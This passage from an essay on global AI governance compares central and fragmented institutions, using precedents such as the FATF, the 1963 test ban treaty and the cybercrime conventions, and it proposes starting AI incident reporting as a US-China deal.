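Forum shopping means taking a subject or dispute to whichever institution is most likely to give the desired result. Overlapping bodies make this easier, and powerful countries can do it best. In the 1980s, developing countries had a majority in the UN agency for intellectual property and resisted stronger patent rules. The United States and its allies moved the subject into trade talks, where they had more bargaining power. The resulting 1994 agreement required most WTO members to protect patents, including those on medicines.

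Two tribunals can also hear the same dispute. In 2000 the European Community complained to the WTO because Chile would not let Spanish boats land swordfish in its ports. The two sides also took the question of conserving the fish to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The rulings could have conflicted, but both cases stopped when the parties made a temporary deal in 2001. A ban on importing unsafe AI could also lead to parallel cases with conflicting rulings.

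Supporters of a central institution can fairly say that it would reduce this problem. But the institution would have to cover trade, human rights and security to remove the problem entirely, and the United States is least willing to accept a body with such wide powers.

#### Legitimacy and poorer countries

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which many frameworks for AI exist, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. One reason is that a small foreign ministry can't afford to send experts to Geneva, Paris, Shanghai and New Delhi in the same year.

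Membership also affects what gets discussed. In consultations before the UN's Geneva Dialogue, governments put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A club of rich countries concerned mainly about advanced models could easily ignore what most governments want, and then have trouble getting them to adopt its rules.

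Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue for a UN-centred system partly because models and data cross borders and are hard to contain with national rules. They cite an EU count of 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 affected more than one member state. That is only about 3%, which suggests that national bodies could handle many incidents. But the figure understates the international problem, because an attack on one country often comes from another.

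The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is good evidence both for and against small groups. The G7 started it in 1989. It has only about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that being put on its "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. So a small group can make rules that work almost everywhere, but most of the countries under this pressure had little say in writing them.

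In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmented governance, but that a badly designed one might be worse because it would be hard to replace. Their conclusion makes sense for AI because governments still disagree about what such a body should measure. They could, for instance, create one institution for reporting incidents without giving it authority over autonomous weapons or trade.

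### Do small agreements grow into universal ones?

Negotiations among fewer states sometimes work better. In July 1963, a month after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union met with Britain in Moscow and took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Larger talks had failed for years. About a hundred other states signed within months. The treaty still did not include every nuclear power, because France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere.

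The more recent Budapest Convention on cybercrime is a less encouraging example for small groups that expect others to follow. It began in the Council of Europe in 2001 and now has about eighty parties, but Russia never joined, and India objected that it had no part in the drafting. Russia campaigned instead for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The UN treaty's drafters borrowed heavily from the Budapest text, but human rights groups and technology companies warned that the new treaty could help repressive governments obtain data on their critics.

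The UN cybercrime treaty has a stronger dispute clause than its smaller predecessor, the Budapest Convention. If negotiations fail, one party can take another to arbitration, and then to the ICJ if they can't agree on how to organise the arbitration, although a state can opt out of this when it joins. But the UN treaty lacks some protections that supporters of the Budapest Convention valued.

China apparently sees no conflict between bilateral talks on AI and governance through the UN. Its foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance while also asking for the UN to have a central role, Yeni Şafak reports. Specialists in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving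 open models. One thought the UN could best serve as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing bodies.

An agreement on reporting AI incidents would be a good candidate to start as a bilateral deal. The United States and China could agree on which incidents require a warning and what form it should take, then open the system to other governments. Countries such as Australia would benefit from earlier warnings even if they had no influence over the original terms. But other countries would have more reason to trust the system if they could help revise the rules and take complaints about late or false reports to someone other than the US or Chinese government.
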